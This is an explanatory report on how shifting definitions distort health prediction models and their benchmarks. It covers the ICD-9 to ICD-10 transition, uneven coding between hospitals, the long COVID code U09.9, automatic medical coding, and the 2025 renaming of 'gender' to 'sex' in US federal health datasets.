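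The researchers' estimate of the admission year can also be wrong by a year in either direction, because MIMIC-IV gives dates in three-year bands. They found the break at 2014, a year before the actual switch, and acknowledge that their method of assigning years may make it look sharper than it was. Their conclusions stayed the same when they used the three-year bands instead, but the 2014 to 2016 band contains both ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes.

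Even with the merging, some chapters, including circulatory and endocrine diseases, shrank after the switch, while others, such as medical imaging and unexplained symptoms, grew. The share of patients who died was stable. By contrast, in the insurance claims that Ellis and colleagues studied, 11 of 19 diagnosis chapters showed a detectable break in October 2015, but none changed by as much as 20%. The Boston inputs also included procedures, which moved to a new code list at the same time. This and changes at the hospital itself may each explain part of the difference.

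A model like this one could not run at a patient's bedside because coders finalise diagnosis codes only after discharge, as Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*. Their models, trained only on these codes, predicted deaths in MIMIC-IV with an AUC of about 0.97, partly because the codes include "brain death" and "encounter for palliative care". They also checked 92 published MIMIC studies that predicted events within a single hospital stay and found that 37 used that stay's codes as inputs. The nine diagnoses in the sepsis experiment are less of a concern because they are chronic conditions, which doctors usually know about beforehand.

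A hospital that avoided this mistake would use codes from a patient's earlier visits. In late 2015, most of those would still have been ICD-9 codes, and ICD-10 codes would have replaced them gradually. A model that received the new codes untranslated might therefore have worsened over months or years, which is harder to notice than a sudden drop in performance.

### How doctors and coders used the new list

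The General Equivalence Mappings, a crosswalk between the old and new codes, match codes by meaning. They were finished before American clinicians had used the new codes on patients, so they could not reflect how people would choose among them. *Are ICD codes reliable for observational studies?* (Nelson, Yin and colleagues, 2024) checked the mappings against practice in the Veterans Affairs health system, which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the US military. The study sorted old and new codes into clusters that the mappings treat as equivalent, and used statistical and deep-learning models to predict how often the new codes in each cluster would appear from how often people had used the old ones.

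For many of the 687 most-used clusters, the actual number was far from the prediction. The researchers reviewed a random sample by hand and judged that 66% of the clusters had problematic changes, with no apparent explanation for 37%. The pattern also differed widely between sites, so an average correction for the whole system would be wrong at many hospitals and could make the data at some of them worse.

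Yoon and Chow (2017), in *Comparing chronic condition rates*, found a more reassuring result in the same health system. They defined 34 chronic conditions in both ICD-9 and ICD-10, applied the definitions to a million patients, and found similar rates for most conditions before and after the switch. The two studies are compatible because a definition that covers every diabetes code is unaffected when doctors change from one of those codes to another, and a system-wide rate can hold steady while rates rise at some hospitals and fall at others. This suggests that broad model inputs, such as "any diabetes code", are safer than narrow ones.

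A category's count can also jump because of the rule that groups the codes. Ellis and colleagues compared two federal systems that insurers and researchers use to group tens of thousands of codes into a manageable number of categories. In each system, about 16% of the categories rose or fell by at least 20% at the switch to ICD-10. Recorded heart attacks rose by 131% in the system that the government uses to share money among insurers under the Affordable Care Act, because in 2015 that system began to count a common type of heart attack that the other system already included. The other system showed no meaningful change in the same claims. A model trained on the first system's heart attack category would have received more than twice as many positive cases after the switch, even though the patients had not changed.

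The category for diabetes with chronic complications grew by 92% in the insurers' system. Clinical reviewers attributed the changes in the system's diabetes categories largely to new ICD-10 codes that combine diabetes with another condition. Under ICD-9, a doctor might record diabetes and low blood sugar separately, and the system would not necessarily count the diabetes as complicated. ICD-10 has one code for both, which puts the patient in a complications category. If the patients who moved into a complications category are less ill than those already in it, a model trained on ICD-9 data will overestimate their risk.

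The recorded frequency of some diagnoses kept changing after the switch in October 2015. Over the next 26 months, diabetes with chronic complications rose by a further 24 percentage points relative to its old trend. In each grouping system, nearly one category in ten had a similarly large change in trend. These later changes may include real changes in health, but many probably come from doctors, coders and software makers getting used to the new list. A developer who checked a model's inputs only at the switch would have missed them.

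The software that doctors use to look up diagnoses can also alter the counts. *Impact of ICD-10-CM Transition on Mental Health Diagnoses Recording* found little change in seven of eight types of mental health diagnosis across ten health systems. The exception was psychosis other than schizophrenia and schizoaffective disorder, where recorded diagnoses fell. The researchers attribute the fall to the search terms that the software linked to each code. In hospital records from Medicare, the insurance programme for older Americans, psychoses rose by 10.9%, according to a study described in *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10*. The two categories are not identical, but they changed in opposite directions, so a correction factor from one dataset may not suit another.

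Some developers have checked the data as well as the official crosswalk. *High dimensional predictions of suicide risk in 4.2 million US Veterans* plotted how often each group of codes appeared over time and compared the most common ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes for each input. This can reveal a jump that the crosswalk would miss, although someone still has to decide whether the jump is real. *Identifying Probable Dementia in Undiagnosed Black and White Americans* used the crosswalk alone and turned each cluster of linked codes into a single input. That is easier to automate, but it assumes that clinicians used the codes as the crosswalk implies, and Nelson and colleagues found that they often did not.

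Another approach is to infer diagnoses from the rest of the record instead of relying on the recorded codes. *Machine-Learned Codes from EHR Data Predict Hard Outcomes* (Yin, Shao and colleagues, 2025) did this for 894,154 outpatient visits by veterans. Its model estimated how likely each visit was to receive a code from each of 200 blocks of related ICD codes. These estimates predicted death and readmission within 90 days better than the codes that people had assigned. The comparison favours the model somewhat, since 200 probabilities can contain much more information than the code from one visit.

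### Models that read descriptions

*Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* (2026) notes that most models of hospital records treat each diagnosis code as an arbitrary symbol. Such a model treats 576.2 in ICD-9 and K83.1 in ICD-10 as unrelated, although both mean "obstruction of bile duct". An alternative is to give the model those words, which are the same in both revisions.

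Hur, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Heterogeneous Electronic Health Records Systems via Text-Based Code Embedding*, built an early model of this kind. A neural network converts the description of each code into a list of numbers, and the prediction model uses those numbers in place of the code. In their tests, it did better overall than a model based on code identifiers. Some of these tests moved models between two hospital databases that use different codes. With large language models, developers no longer need to train the text component themselves. *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025) reports that language models given plain descriptions instead of codes matched a specialised hospital-records model across 15 prediction tasks. On British records, the language models did significantly better on some tasks, partly because the specialised model's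 fixed list of codes covered fewer of those used there. However, language models need much more computing power.

*PORTER* (2026) applies the idea to a model trained from the start on hospital records. The model matched a comparable one with a fixed code list across 74 tasks at its home site and transferred better on 31 of 36 tasks at another hospital. A new hospital also has different patients and doctors, so the researchers ran a separate test that changed only the vocabulary. Such tests are better evidence about a code switch than comparisons between hospitals. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (2026), for instance, acknowledges that its external results mix the effects of unfamiliar codes with those of different patients and institutions.

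A simpler option is to give a language model only the codes and rely on what it learned about them in training. *Large Language Models for Drug Overdose Prediction from Longitudinal Medical Records* (2025) tried this with GPT-4o and a medical model, MedGemma, because codes make prompts much shorter. This approach is risky with records that span the switch, since some codes exist in both revisions with different meanings. For example, V27.0 means the birth of a single live baby in ICD-9 and an injured motorcyclist in ICD-10.

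Code descriptions solve the problem of renamed codes and help with split ones, because phrases like "burn of third degree of abdominal wall" and "corrosion of third degree of abdominal wall" are similar. They don't help when the same words begin to apply to different patients. A model trained on ICD-9 records, where doctors often noted diabetes and hypoglycemia separately, will interpret the phrase "diabetes with hypoglycemia" correctly but may still estimate the patient's risk incorrectly.

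Developers will face these problems again with ICD-11, which health ministries in several countries are already moving to. *Ontology-Compiled 2D Clinical State Fields with Bidirectional Diffusion Encoders* (2026) uses published descriptions so that a model that assigns codes to clinical notes can switch from ICD-9 to other revisions without retraining. For models that take codes as inputs, much of the translation should be simpler than it was in 2015. *Assessing the impact of transitioning to 11th revision of the International Classification* found a single ICD-11 translation for 24,792 US ICD-10 codes, several for 3,453, and none for 927.

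## Diagnosis codes as the outcome a model must predict

The neural network in the sepsis experiment got visibly worse after 2015 because its inputs had changed while the definition of sepsis had not. A change in the outcome is harder to notice. Developers usually split one set of records into training and test data. If a new definition of a disease applies to both, the model is trained and tested on that definition, so its score stays good even though it now predicts something different.

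### Training records that mix two definitions

Developers who want more data often pool records from before and after a change. In a hypothetical training set, 60% of the records use a definition that 2% of patients meet, and 40% use one that 5% meet. If nothing in the records lets the model tell the two apart, its average prediction is

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 5% = 3.2%

The model's average prediction of 3.2% is wrong under both definitions. A hospital with 10,000 similar patients would plan for 320 cases, instead of 200 under the old definition or 500 under the new one. But a random test sample contains the same mixture of records, so 3.2% of the test patients have the outcome and the model's average prediction looks exactly right.

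The AUC wouldn't reveal the problem either, because a model could rank patients well under the new definition and still predict, on average, about two thirds of their true risk. That does little harm if doctors use the model to choose the 100 patients who most need attention. It matters more if they treat everyone with a predicted risk above 4%, because some patients whose true risk is 5% or 6% will fall below that threshold.

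Testing the model only on the newest records would expose the error, as long as the developer knows when the definition changed and the hospital has seen enough cases since then.

### The same conditions at two children's hospitals

The use of diagnosis codes can differ between hospitals as it can between periods. *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* (Guo, Morse and colleagues, 2024) compared the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto with Lucile Packard Children's Hospital in California. The study covered seven conditions that a blood test can detect and about 84,000 admissions between 2018 and 2022. For each admission, it recorded whether the child had a diagnosis code for the condition and whether a test result had passed a fixed threshold. The table uses the study's thresholds for moderate severity. An odds ratio above 1 means the code, or a test result past the threshold,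 was more common in California after adjustment for age.

| Condition | Coded, Toronto | Coded, California | Odds ratio | Positive test, Toronto | Positive test, California | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperkalemia (high potassium) | 0.1% | 1.4% | 18.4 | 3.3% | 4.6% | 1.4 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.3% | 4.6% | 15.1 | 2.8% | 6.3% | 2.1 |
| Thrombocytopenia (few platelets) | 0.3% | 8.7% | 14.8 | 7.0% | 9.5% | 1.4 |
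| Anemia | 1.6% | 17.2% | 9.7 | 28.7% | 38.3% | 1.6 |
| Hypoglycemia (low blood sugar) | 0.4% | 1.7% | 4.3 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 1.4 |
| Hyponatremia (low sodium) | 0.7% | 2.9% | 4.2 | 1.5% | 3.7% | 2.5 |
| Neutropenia (few of one type of white blood cell) | 1.3% | 3.2% | 2.2 | 5.6% | 4.8% | 0.9 |

The California hospital coded all seven conditions more often, and the test results don't explain the difference. Low sodium is a partial exception, because tests found it considerably more often there. The fixed thresholds give a fairer comparison than each hospital's own normal range, since the two hospitals define that range differently. By their own ranges, high potassium was more common in Toronto (9.2% of admissions, against 6.5% in California).

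Neither hospital's codes are a good record of who had the condition. When Guo and colleagues included adult patients at Stanford and all severity levels, the codes appeared in an average of only 20% of admissions with a positive test, and rarely in admissions without one. The researchers could not establish why the hospitals differ. Billing gives US hospitals a reason to record more diagnoses, but the two hospitals also store and process their data differently.

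Guo and colleagues did not move a model from one hospital to the other, but a model trained in California to predict the hyperkalemia code would give an average risk of about 1.4%. In Toronto, only 38 of 59,298 admissions had the code, so the model would appear to overestimate the risk more than twentyfold, even if it was right about the children's potassium. Staff in Toronto could retrain it on their own codes and get a good score, but it would then predict which few cases are recorded there.

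A blood test with the same numerical threshold in both places makes a better target. It is still imperfect, because the Toronto hospital tested children less often and may have missed more cases.

Coding also varied between wards. In California, wards with more abnormal results generally had more codes, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.87 depending on the condition. In Toronto, the correlations were 0.01 to 0.36, so a model trained on the Toronto codes could learn which wards record diagnoses instead of which children are ill.

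### Long COVID before and after its code

Many diseases have no blood test to use instead of a diagnosis code. One is long COVID, in which symptoms persist or appear weeks after an infection. Patients had named it by the spring of 2020, but the US diagnosis code, U09.9, did not become available until October 2021.

Emily Pfaff and colleagues published an early model in 2022, using the National COVID Cohort Collaborative, a US database that pools records from many health systems. They had no diagnosis code for long COVID and no agreed definition, so they used attendance at a specialist long COVID clinic as a stand-in. Three health systems supplied lists of such patients, 597 in all. *Immunological Mechanisms and Machine Learning Applications in Post-COVID-19 Syndrome*, a review, gives the model's AUCs as 0.92 for all patients, 0.90 for those who had been in hospital with COVID, and 0.85 for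 the rest.

Those models predicted who would go to a long COVID clinic, so a person with the same symptoms but no referral counted as a negative example. One of the strongest predictors was how often a patient saw doctors. Long COVID makes people seek care, but people who see doctors often are also more likely to get a referral, and the models could not separate these two effects.

The new code, U09.9, gave developers a simpler outcome to predict. *Predictive models of long COVID* used the same national database and defined long COVID by that code alone, which it presents as a rigorous definition. Both groups described their models as predicting long COVID, even though they trained them on different outcomes, clinic visits in the first case and the U09.9 code in the second.

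The code also made older records misleading. Before October 2021, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors to record long COVID as B94.8, a code for the after-effects of various infectious diseases. A patient from early 2021 without U09.9 may well have had long COVID. If a developer treats the missing code as a negative, the result is an extreme version of the mixed training set. Suppose 60% of the records predate the code and 2% of later patients have it. The model's average prediction would be 0.8%, and it could learn to treat anything typical of the early pandemic, such as a drug doctors later stopped using, as evidence against long COVID.

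Even after October 2021, some groups of patients were more likely than others to receive the code. *Coding long COVID* (Pfaff, Madlock-Brown and colleagues, 2023) examined 33,782 patients who received it at 34 health systems over the first eight months. Women made up 66.9% of them, compared with 55.6% of all COVID patients at the same health systems. White patients made up 71.8%, compared with 61.1%, and people from areas with little poverty or unemployment were also over-represented. The researchers doubt that this reflects who was ill, because poorer areas had more COVID cases and deaths, and they suspect unequal access to care instead.

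A model trained on U09.9 would learn this pattern and tend to underestimate the risk for people whom doctors rarely diagnose. A fairness audit that used the same code to count the model's errors might find nothing wrong. If the model gave a low risk to a Black patient who had long COVID but no code, the audit would count the prediction as correct.

Maripuri, Dey and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization of Post–COVID-19 Definitions and Clinical Coding Practices*, checked the code U09.9 against the charts of 900 patients from the Veterans Health Administration, the Boston hospital behind the MIMIC databases, and a health system in Pittsburgh. Following the World Health Organization's definition, they looked for at least two new symptoms that had lasted 60 days or more, including one from a list of 11 core symptoms. Of the patients with the code, 23%, 30% and 62% met this definition in the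 three health systems. The code identified only 5% to 19% of the patients who met it. In all three systems, a larger share of coded patients qualified when the definition required one core symptom instead of two symptoms, so part of the apparent error comes from the definition the reviewers chose.

The code's meaning also changed over time within one organisation. Among veterans with U09.9, 44.6% of those infected before September 2021 met the two-symptom definition, compared with 22.7% of those infected later. Maripuri and colleagues attribute the higher figure to doctors who went back and added the code for earlier patients. Those doctors could presumably see whose symptoms had lasted, while some later patients received the code within a month of infection. A model trained on the first group and tested on the second would be tested on a different outcome from the one it learned to predict,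 even though both are coded U09.9.

Castro, Gainer and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization and validation of EHR computable phenotypes for Long COVID*, linked the medical records of 1,501 volunteers to surveys of their symptoms. Based on a research index that scores 11 symptoms, 376 people counted as highly symptomatic. Only 15% of them had U09.9 in their records. Including the older code B94.8 raised this to 34%, and about two thirds of the people with either code were highly symptomatic. If anyone with at least one symptom on the index counts as a case, 91% of the people with either code qualify, but the codes identify only 19% of all cases.

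The researchers then trained a model to predict the high symptom score from the records. Its AUC was 0.80, well below the 0.92 of the 2022 model, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 2022 model predicted clinic visits, which medical records capture well, while many symptoms never get a code. The two studies also tested different patients. At a threshold meant to give false alarms for 5% of people without severe symptoms, the new model found 47% of the people who had them, about three times as many as U09.9 did.

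The volunteers were better educated than the general population, and no one has tested the model in another health system. Researchers are still revising the symptom index, so the target may change again.

### Models that assign the codes themselves

Hospitals employ coders to read clinical notes and choose the codes for each visit. Automatic medical coding gives some or all of this work to a model, which may have to pick dozens of codes for one patient. The official list is the full set of codes the model may choose from.

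US authorities update that list every October and occasionally in between, as in April 2020, when COVID received its own code, U07.1. A model that chooses from a fixed set of codes can't assign a new one until a developer adds it, and at first there are no past examples to learn from. Most existing codes also have few examples; about 70% of those in *Bridging the Version Gap* (2026) appear fewer than ten times. The paper states that models trained for one version of the ICD don't transfer to others, although training on several versions together helps, especially with rare codes.

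#### What the benchmarks contain

Benchmarks keep the diagnosis codes that were in force when hospitals created the records. MIMIC-III, the older standard benchmark, covers intensive care patients in Boston from 2001 to 2012 and uses only ICD-9. *Data Drift in Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes* (Grundmann, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of its successor, MIMIC-IV, that covers 2008 to 2019. MIMIC-IV adds several hundred thousand stays outside intensive care, and 58% of its diagnosis codes are in ICD-9 and the rest in ICD-10. Procedure codes changed even more than diagnosis codes between the two revisions, from about 3,900 codes to about 72,000.

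A higher score on one benchmark than on the other therefore doesn't show that a model is better. The model may have had fewer codes to choose from or different kinds of patients. Researchers who use MIMIC-IV can test each revision of the codes separately or translate all the codes into one revision, and these choices also produce different tests.

Some ICD-9 labels were translated from ICD-10. For *MDACE* (2023), professional coders reread some of the MIMIC-III charts and marked the passages that supported each code. They worked in ICD-10, because most coders now know it better, and software translated their codes into ICD-9. All but two of the codes had a translation, but a code chosen from ICD-10 categories and then translated may differ from the one a coder using ICD-9 would have chosen in 2010.

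Grundmann and colleagues measured how a change of ICD revision affects a related task, predicting discharge diagnoses from a patient's admission notes. They trained models on MIMIC-III and tested them on intensive care patients from MIMIC-IV, after translating the ICD-10 codes into ICD-9 and keeping only the first three digits. For diagnoses, one model's AUC was 0.771 for patients whose records had used ICD-9 and 0.770 for those whose records had used ICD-10. For procedures, its AUC fell from 0.896 to 0.859. A second model's results are less useful because its listed ICD-9 scores are identical to its scores on a different group of patients, which looks like a copying error.

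The result for diagnoses is reassuring, but the test left out the hardest cases. When the codes were kept at full length, about 80% of the admissions had at least one diagnosis code that software could not translate reliably. Shortening the codes solved many of these problems, and the researchers removed the notes that still had one. Some of the problem codes were for common conditions. For example, the ICD-10 code for a single, unspecified episode of depression has two possible translations in ICD-9, so the test probably excluded many patients with depression. The experiment shows that a model can work with a new revision when the codes it must predict are broad and translate reliably, but it is weak evidence about the detailed codes that hospitals put on bills.

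#### How language models score

Scores depend heavily on how much help a model gets. In *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025), de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues tested 33 language models on 437 short clinical expressions in Brazilian Portuguese. A search engine first found likely matches, and the language model chose among them. The researchers measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model finds most of the correct codes and adds few wrong ones. Twenty-eight models scored above 0.8 and ten above 0.85, with OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro among the best.

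Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones would probably do better. But the task was much easier than coding a hospital stay. The codes came from the International Classification of Primary Care, a far shorter list than ICD-10, and each expression was a brief phrase instead of a long note.

Without such help or any training on the task, scores can be much lower. *Ontology-Compiled 2D Clinical State Fields with Bidirectional Diffusion Encoders* reports a test on English notes in which the best description-based method found 27% of the correct ICD-10 codes among its leading suggestions. When the researchers cut half the characters from every description, the share fell to 16%. An annual update changes far less text than that, but the result shows how much this kind of model depends on the wording of the official list.

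Training on coded notes can matter more than the choice of language model. *Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (2026) cites earlier work in which a version of Meta's LLaMA with such training clearly outperformed GPT-3.5 without it. Both models are long out of date, so the comparison is weak evidence of how large the advantage is today.

#### Retired codes, new codes and wrong codes

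A single accuracy score can hide errors that come from using the wrong edition of the list. Suppose a benchmark includes a note from August 2021 about a patient who still has symptoms months after COVID. The record has B94.8, as the CDC advised at the time. A model could give several answers:

| Model's answer | Status of the code | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B94.8 | Recommended in August 2021 | The model matched the record |
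| U09.9 | Valid since October 2021 | The model used a later edition |
| 139.8 | The ICD-9 counterpart, retired in October 2015 | The model used an earlier edition |
| K83.1 | Valid, but means a blocked bile duct | The model misunderstood the note |
| A code that was never on any list | Invalid | The model invented a code |

If the benchmark accepts only the code in the record, the last four answers are equally wrong. But a developer might fix the two edition errors with a crosswalk or by giving the model the right code list. Mistaking long COVID for a blocked bile duct is a more serious problem. U09.9 is also the code a hospital would want for the same patient today.

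De Almeida and colleagues checked whether each answer was a valid code as well as whether it was correct, and found that most models rarely invented codes. A validity check can also catch codes that had been retired or had not yet taken effect, but only if it uses the edition in force on the date of the visit. Checking against today's list would wrongly accept U09.9 for the note from August 2021, and checking against every code ever issued would also accept 139.8.

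Another approach is to report results for each edition, since an average could hide a year in which the method failed. *Ontology-Compiled 2D Clinical State Fields with Bidirectional Diffusion Encoders* reports separate scores for 13 annual versions of the groups that Medicare uses to set hospital payments. Building the official grouping rules into the model improved accuracy in every version, by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points.

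A benchmark score measures performance only on the codes in the benchmark. A model could get every answer right on records that end in 2019 and still be unable to code a COVID patient, because those records contain no COVID cases.

ICD-11 will make scoring harder because coders can combine its codes. According to *Automated Clinical Coding* (2022), ICD-11's roughly 17,000 codes can, in combination, describe more than 1.6 million clinical situations. Evaluators will have to decide how much credit to give a model that names the right disease but leaves out a detail, or that describes the same patient with a different combination of codes.

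## US federal datasets in which gender was renamed sex

In early 2025, US agencies changed the word "gender" to "sex" in more than a hundred public health datasets. Few of those datasets came with any notice of the change, whereas a new edition of the ICD comes with a start date and an official crosswalk. It is still unclear whether the agencies changed only the labels or the recorded values as well.

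### The January 2025 order

On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14168, *Defending Women From Gender Ideology Extremism and Restoring Biological Truth* (2025). It defines sex as a person's "immutable biological classification as either male or female". It defines a female as someone who belongs, "at conception", to the sex that produces the large reproductive cell, and a male as someone who belongs to the sex that produces the small one. Under the order, sex is not a synonym for gender identity and does not include it.

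Federal agencies must use "sex" instead of "gender" in all applicable policies and documents. Forms that require a person's sex must list male or female, and must not ask for gender identity. Agencies must also use the official definitions of sex when they interpret federal law, so these definitions can affect rules for the AI systems the government buys.

The order defines sex as of conception, when nobody observes it, so no form can record it exactly as defined. A dataset still contains whatever a person ticked or a clerk entered.

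### Comparing datasets with their archived copies

Freilich and Kesselheim (2025), in *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government*, examined changes to datasets already published by the health department, the CDC and the Department of Veterans Affairs. They selected the datasets from lists that agencies must keep by law. They looked for older copies in the Internet Archive and compared the two versions with Microsoft Word's comparison tool, as The Journalist's Resource's *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows* explains. The study covers changes between 20 January and 25 March 2025 and excludes datasets that agencies update regularly.

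*July 3 Article in the Lancet* (Mather, 2025), a post on a forum for users of federal data, quotes counts showing that agencies had substantially altered 114 of 232 datasets and had switched "gender" to "sex" in 106 of those. Only 15 of the 114 had a log entry or any other sign of the change. In 89 of the altered datasets, the changes affected how the data were classified, for example in column headers, while in the other 25 they affected only descriptions, such as tags and introductions.

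One of the altered files covers veterans' use of health care in 2021. The Department of Veterans Affairs published it in 2022 and did not change it until 5 March 2025, when the department renamed the "gender" column "sex" and edited the title and description to match. The file's change log was still empty on 1 May.

Many datasets had no archived copy, so the 49% who-knows-how-typical rate may not hold for federal data as a whole.

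The study also compared words, not numbers, and Galvin notes in *Trump officials ‘secretly’ changed US health data in ‘gender ideology’ crackdown* that it is unclear whether the values changed too. For the veterans' file, it seems more likely that only the label changed, because the department could hardly have asked everyone who used its hospitals in 2021 a new question. But it could have substituted values from another field, and only comparing the numbers in the old and new copies would rule that out.

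### The government's reason and the researchers' objection

The agencies had not explained the edits when the study came out. Freilich and Kesselheim suggest that the edits were meant to comply with the order. The timing is consistent with this, since 4% of the changes came in late January and 72% in March. Trump justifies the order on grounds of accuracy, arguing in it that replacing biological sex with a subjective sense of self has corrupted law and policy, and that scientific inquiry and trust in government depend on basing policy on truth.

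The researchers also argue that a column with the wrong label can lead an analyst to a wrong conclusion, because some people answer a question about their sex differently from one about their gender. Freilich adds that undisclosed edits make people doubt federal data in general.

In a quarter of the altered datasets, the change made the labels more consistent, because the agency had already been using both "gender" and "sex" for the same data. In the rest, the labels alone don't show whether people were asked about sex or gender. If a column holds answers about gender identity, calling it "sex" is wrong even by the order's own definitions, which distinguish the two. The order therefore justifies correcting mislabelled columns, but not renaming every column without checking what it contains. The complaint about secrecy applies in either case, because agencies should date and document even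 correct changes.

### What the courts restored

Agencies also took whole datasets offline. The CDC removed 203 databases between 21 January and 11 February 2025, according to an earlier paper that Freilich co-wrote. On 29 January, the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, told agencies to take down public material that promoted "gender ideology".

Doctors for America, an organisation of physicians, sued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management* documents the case. In February 2025 Judge John Bates ordered the health agencies to restore the pages and datasets while the case continued. They did, but added a disclaimer calling the information "extremely inaccurate". In July he ruled that the personnel office had exceeded its authority. He also found that the office and the health department had given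 staff two days or less to comply, without giving detailed reasons. He ordered the agencies to restore the 29 January versions of the pages that the plaintiffs relied on. Public Citizen, whose lawyers represented the doctors, says in its own *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management* that the agencies' last status report, in December 2025, showed that the pages had been restored.

In September 2025, federal officials also settled a lawsuit from the Washington State Medical Association and others by agreeing to restore health web pages and data (Associated Press, *Trump administration agrees to restore federal health data and websites*, 2025).

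The July ruling covered only pages on the plaintiffs' list, and the Department of Veterans Affairs was not a defendant, so the ruling did not reverse every column renaming. Bates also refused to bar future removals, because the government could go "back to the drawing board" and write a lawful policy, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Judge vacates Trump administration's removal of health web pages*.

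### What a new column name does

If the values stay the same, a rename causes three problems for anyone who builds a model on the data. The most obvious is that code that refers to the "gender" column fails, usually with an error that a developer can fix in a minute.

Merging files from before and after the renaming is riskier. A developer might have 6,000 records downloaded in February, with a "gender" column, and 4,000 different records downloaded in April, with a "sex" column. Software that combines files by column name will keep both columns, leaving "gender" blank for 4,000 people and "sex" blank for 6,000. A model trained on the result learns a separate weight for each column. New records fill in only "sex", so the model will use only the weight learned from the smaller file. If the software fills blanks with a default such as "male", it will also record many women as male. A one-line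 crosswalk from "gender" to "sex" prevents these errors if the developer notices that the two columns are the same field.

The third problem is that a researcher who opens a renamed file in a few years may conclude from the documentation that people reported their sex, when they had answered a question about gender. Accuracy tests would not reveal the mistake, because the values and the model's predictions are the same as before.

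Language models that read records as text are a partial exception. Changing the label from "gender" to "sex" changes their input and could change their predictions, even if the value is still "F".

### Forms that ask a different question

Changing a question changes how people answer it. If a form used to offer male, female and nonbinary, and now offers only male and female, someone who would have ticked nonbinary must choose one of the other two or leave the question blank. An analyst cannot use a crosswalk to work out which they would have chosen. Wording alone can also affect who ends up in a category, as happened with the gender identity question in the 2021 census of England and Wales.

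Changes to forms appear to be much more common than the renamed columns in the Lancet study. Mother Jones' *Trump's Minions Have Quietly Disappeared Most Federal Data on Gender Identity* reports that executive orders had affected more than 500 federal databases, and that this order alone accounted for nearly three quarters of the revisions. Most of those revisions removed gender identity options from forms. In at least 60 cases, agencies removed data on sexual orientation, which the order doesn't cover. An analysis by the Movement Advancement Project, an LGBTQ rights organisation, cited in the article found that 83% of changes went through a quick review meant for technical adjustments. Agencies don't invite public comment during that review, so a developer who uses the data could easily miss the change.

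A third kind of change is to withhold answers an agency has already collected, as the Education Department did with its Civil Rights Data Collection, which covers nearly every US public school. The 2023–24 survey went out a month before Trump took office and offered "nonbinary" as a category alongside male and female. *Trump administration scrubs gender-based bullying data from school civil rights survey* (Lurye, 2026) reports that when the department released the results in September 2026, it had replaced every figure related to gender identity with a code meaning "Suppressed in Compliance with Executive Order". Only about 1,800 of more than 13,000 school districts had reported such data, so the figures would not have given a national count, but they could have shown how those districts treated nonbinary students.

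Future surveys won't contain the answers. The U.S. Department of Education's *Mandatory Civil Rights Data Collection* (2025) cites the order as a reason for retiring the nonbinary category. *Education Department Ends Federal Tracking of Bullying and Harassment of Trans Kids* (Walker, 2026) reports that the Office of Management and Budget approved the change in July 2026.

| Change | Example | Effect on the answers | Possible repair |
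| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renamed column | Veterans' health care in 2021 | Probably none | Map the new name to the old one, and keep a note of the original question |
| Different question or options | Forms that now offer only male and female | New answers differ from old ones | Estimate totals, if some people have answered both versions |
| Suppressed answers | Nonbinary students in 2023–24 | A code replaces the public figures | The department would have to release them |

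Software designed for numeric data can mishandle the suppression code. If it treats the code as zero, it will show no allegations of bullying over gender identity at any school.

### What "sex" means in hospital data

AI researchers were careless about this field long before the order. In *Sex Trouble*, Albert and Delano (2022) point out that when a health record has only a "sex" field, the entry could be the patient's sex assigned at birth, the category used for billing, or the patient's gender identity. They found no machine-learning study of health records that explained how the hospital had collected this data or what it meant. One study of suicide risk described its input as gender, although its hospital system only began collecting gender identity in the year the study was published.

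The meaning of the sex field can also change when a hospital adds a field for gender identity. Before records had this field, many transgender patients may have changed their recorded sex so that doctors would treat them with respect. Once it is added, some patients have less reason to do so, and the "sex" column may start to describe people differently even though its name stays the same.

The documentation of MIMIC-IV, a database of Boston hospital patients, defines the "gender" column as the patient's "genotypical sex". MIMIC's *The patients table* uses the same definition for the older MIMIC-III. Taken literally, this would mean the hospital had tested its patients' chromosomes, which is very unlikely for a database of this size. Brown University's *Dataset Demographics* counts 191,984 female and 172,643 male patients in MIMIC-IV. These add up to every patient in the database, so the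 column has no other category and no blanks, which looks more like a required box on a registration form than a laboratory result. The column is also in a table of facts that stay constant for life, so each patient has only one value, even if their hospital record changed between visits. Renaming the column "sex" would make it match its documentation but would not make the data or the definition more accurate.

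A separate gender identity field can still be inaccurate. *When algorithms infer gender*, a review of methods for identifying transgender patients in health records, finds that hospitals often collect gender identity data without following best practice. Clinicians who fill in the field without asking the patient can misjudge the patient's identity. Some methods rely on diagnosis codes instead, so a revision of the ICD could change which patients they identify.

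### When the field changes a prediction

Albert and Delano discuss a 2019 model by Marcus and colleagues that uses health records to find patients who might benefit from drugs that prevent HIV. Male sex was one of the model's six most predictive inputs, and the model could not identify cases among patients recorded as female. If a transgender woman changed her record from M to F, the model would probably lower her estimated risk, although her actual risk had not changed. The developers could not check how well the model worked for patients of different gender identities, because too few transgender patients had a new HIV diagnosis.

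Laboratory results can cause the same problem in a model indirectly, because some tests have different normal ranges for men and women. Suppose a laboratory counts hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, as low if it is below 13 grams per decilitre in men or 12 in women. A transgender man who takes testosterone has a level of 12.5, which is normal if his record has F but low if it has M. Suppose also that a model gives a patient like him a 4% chance of needing a transfusion if the result is normal, and that a low result doubles the odds. His predicted risk is then 4% with F and 7.7% with M.

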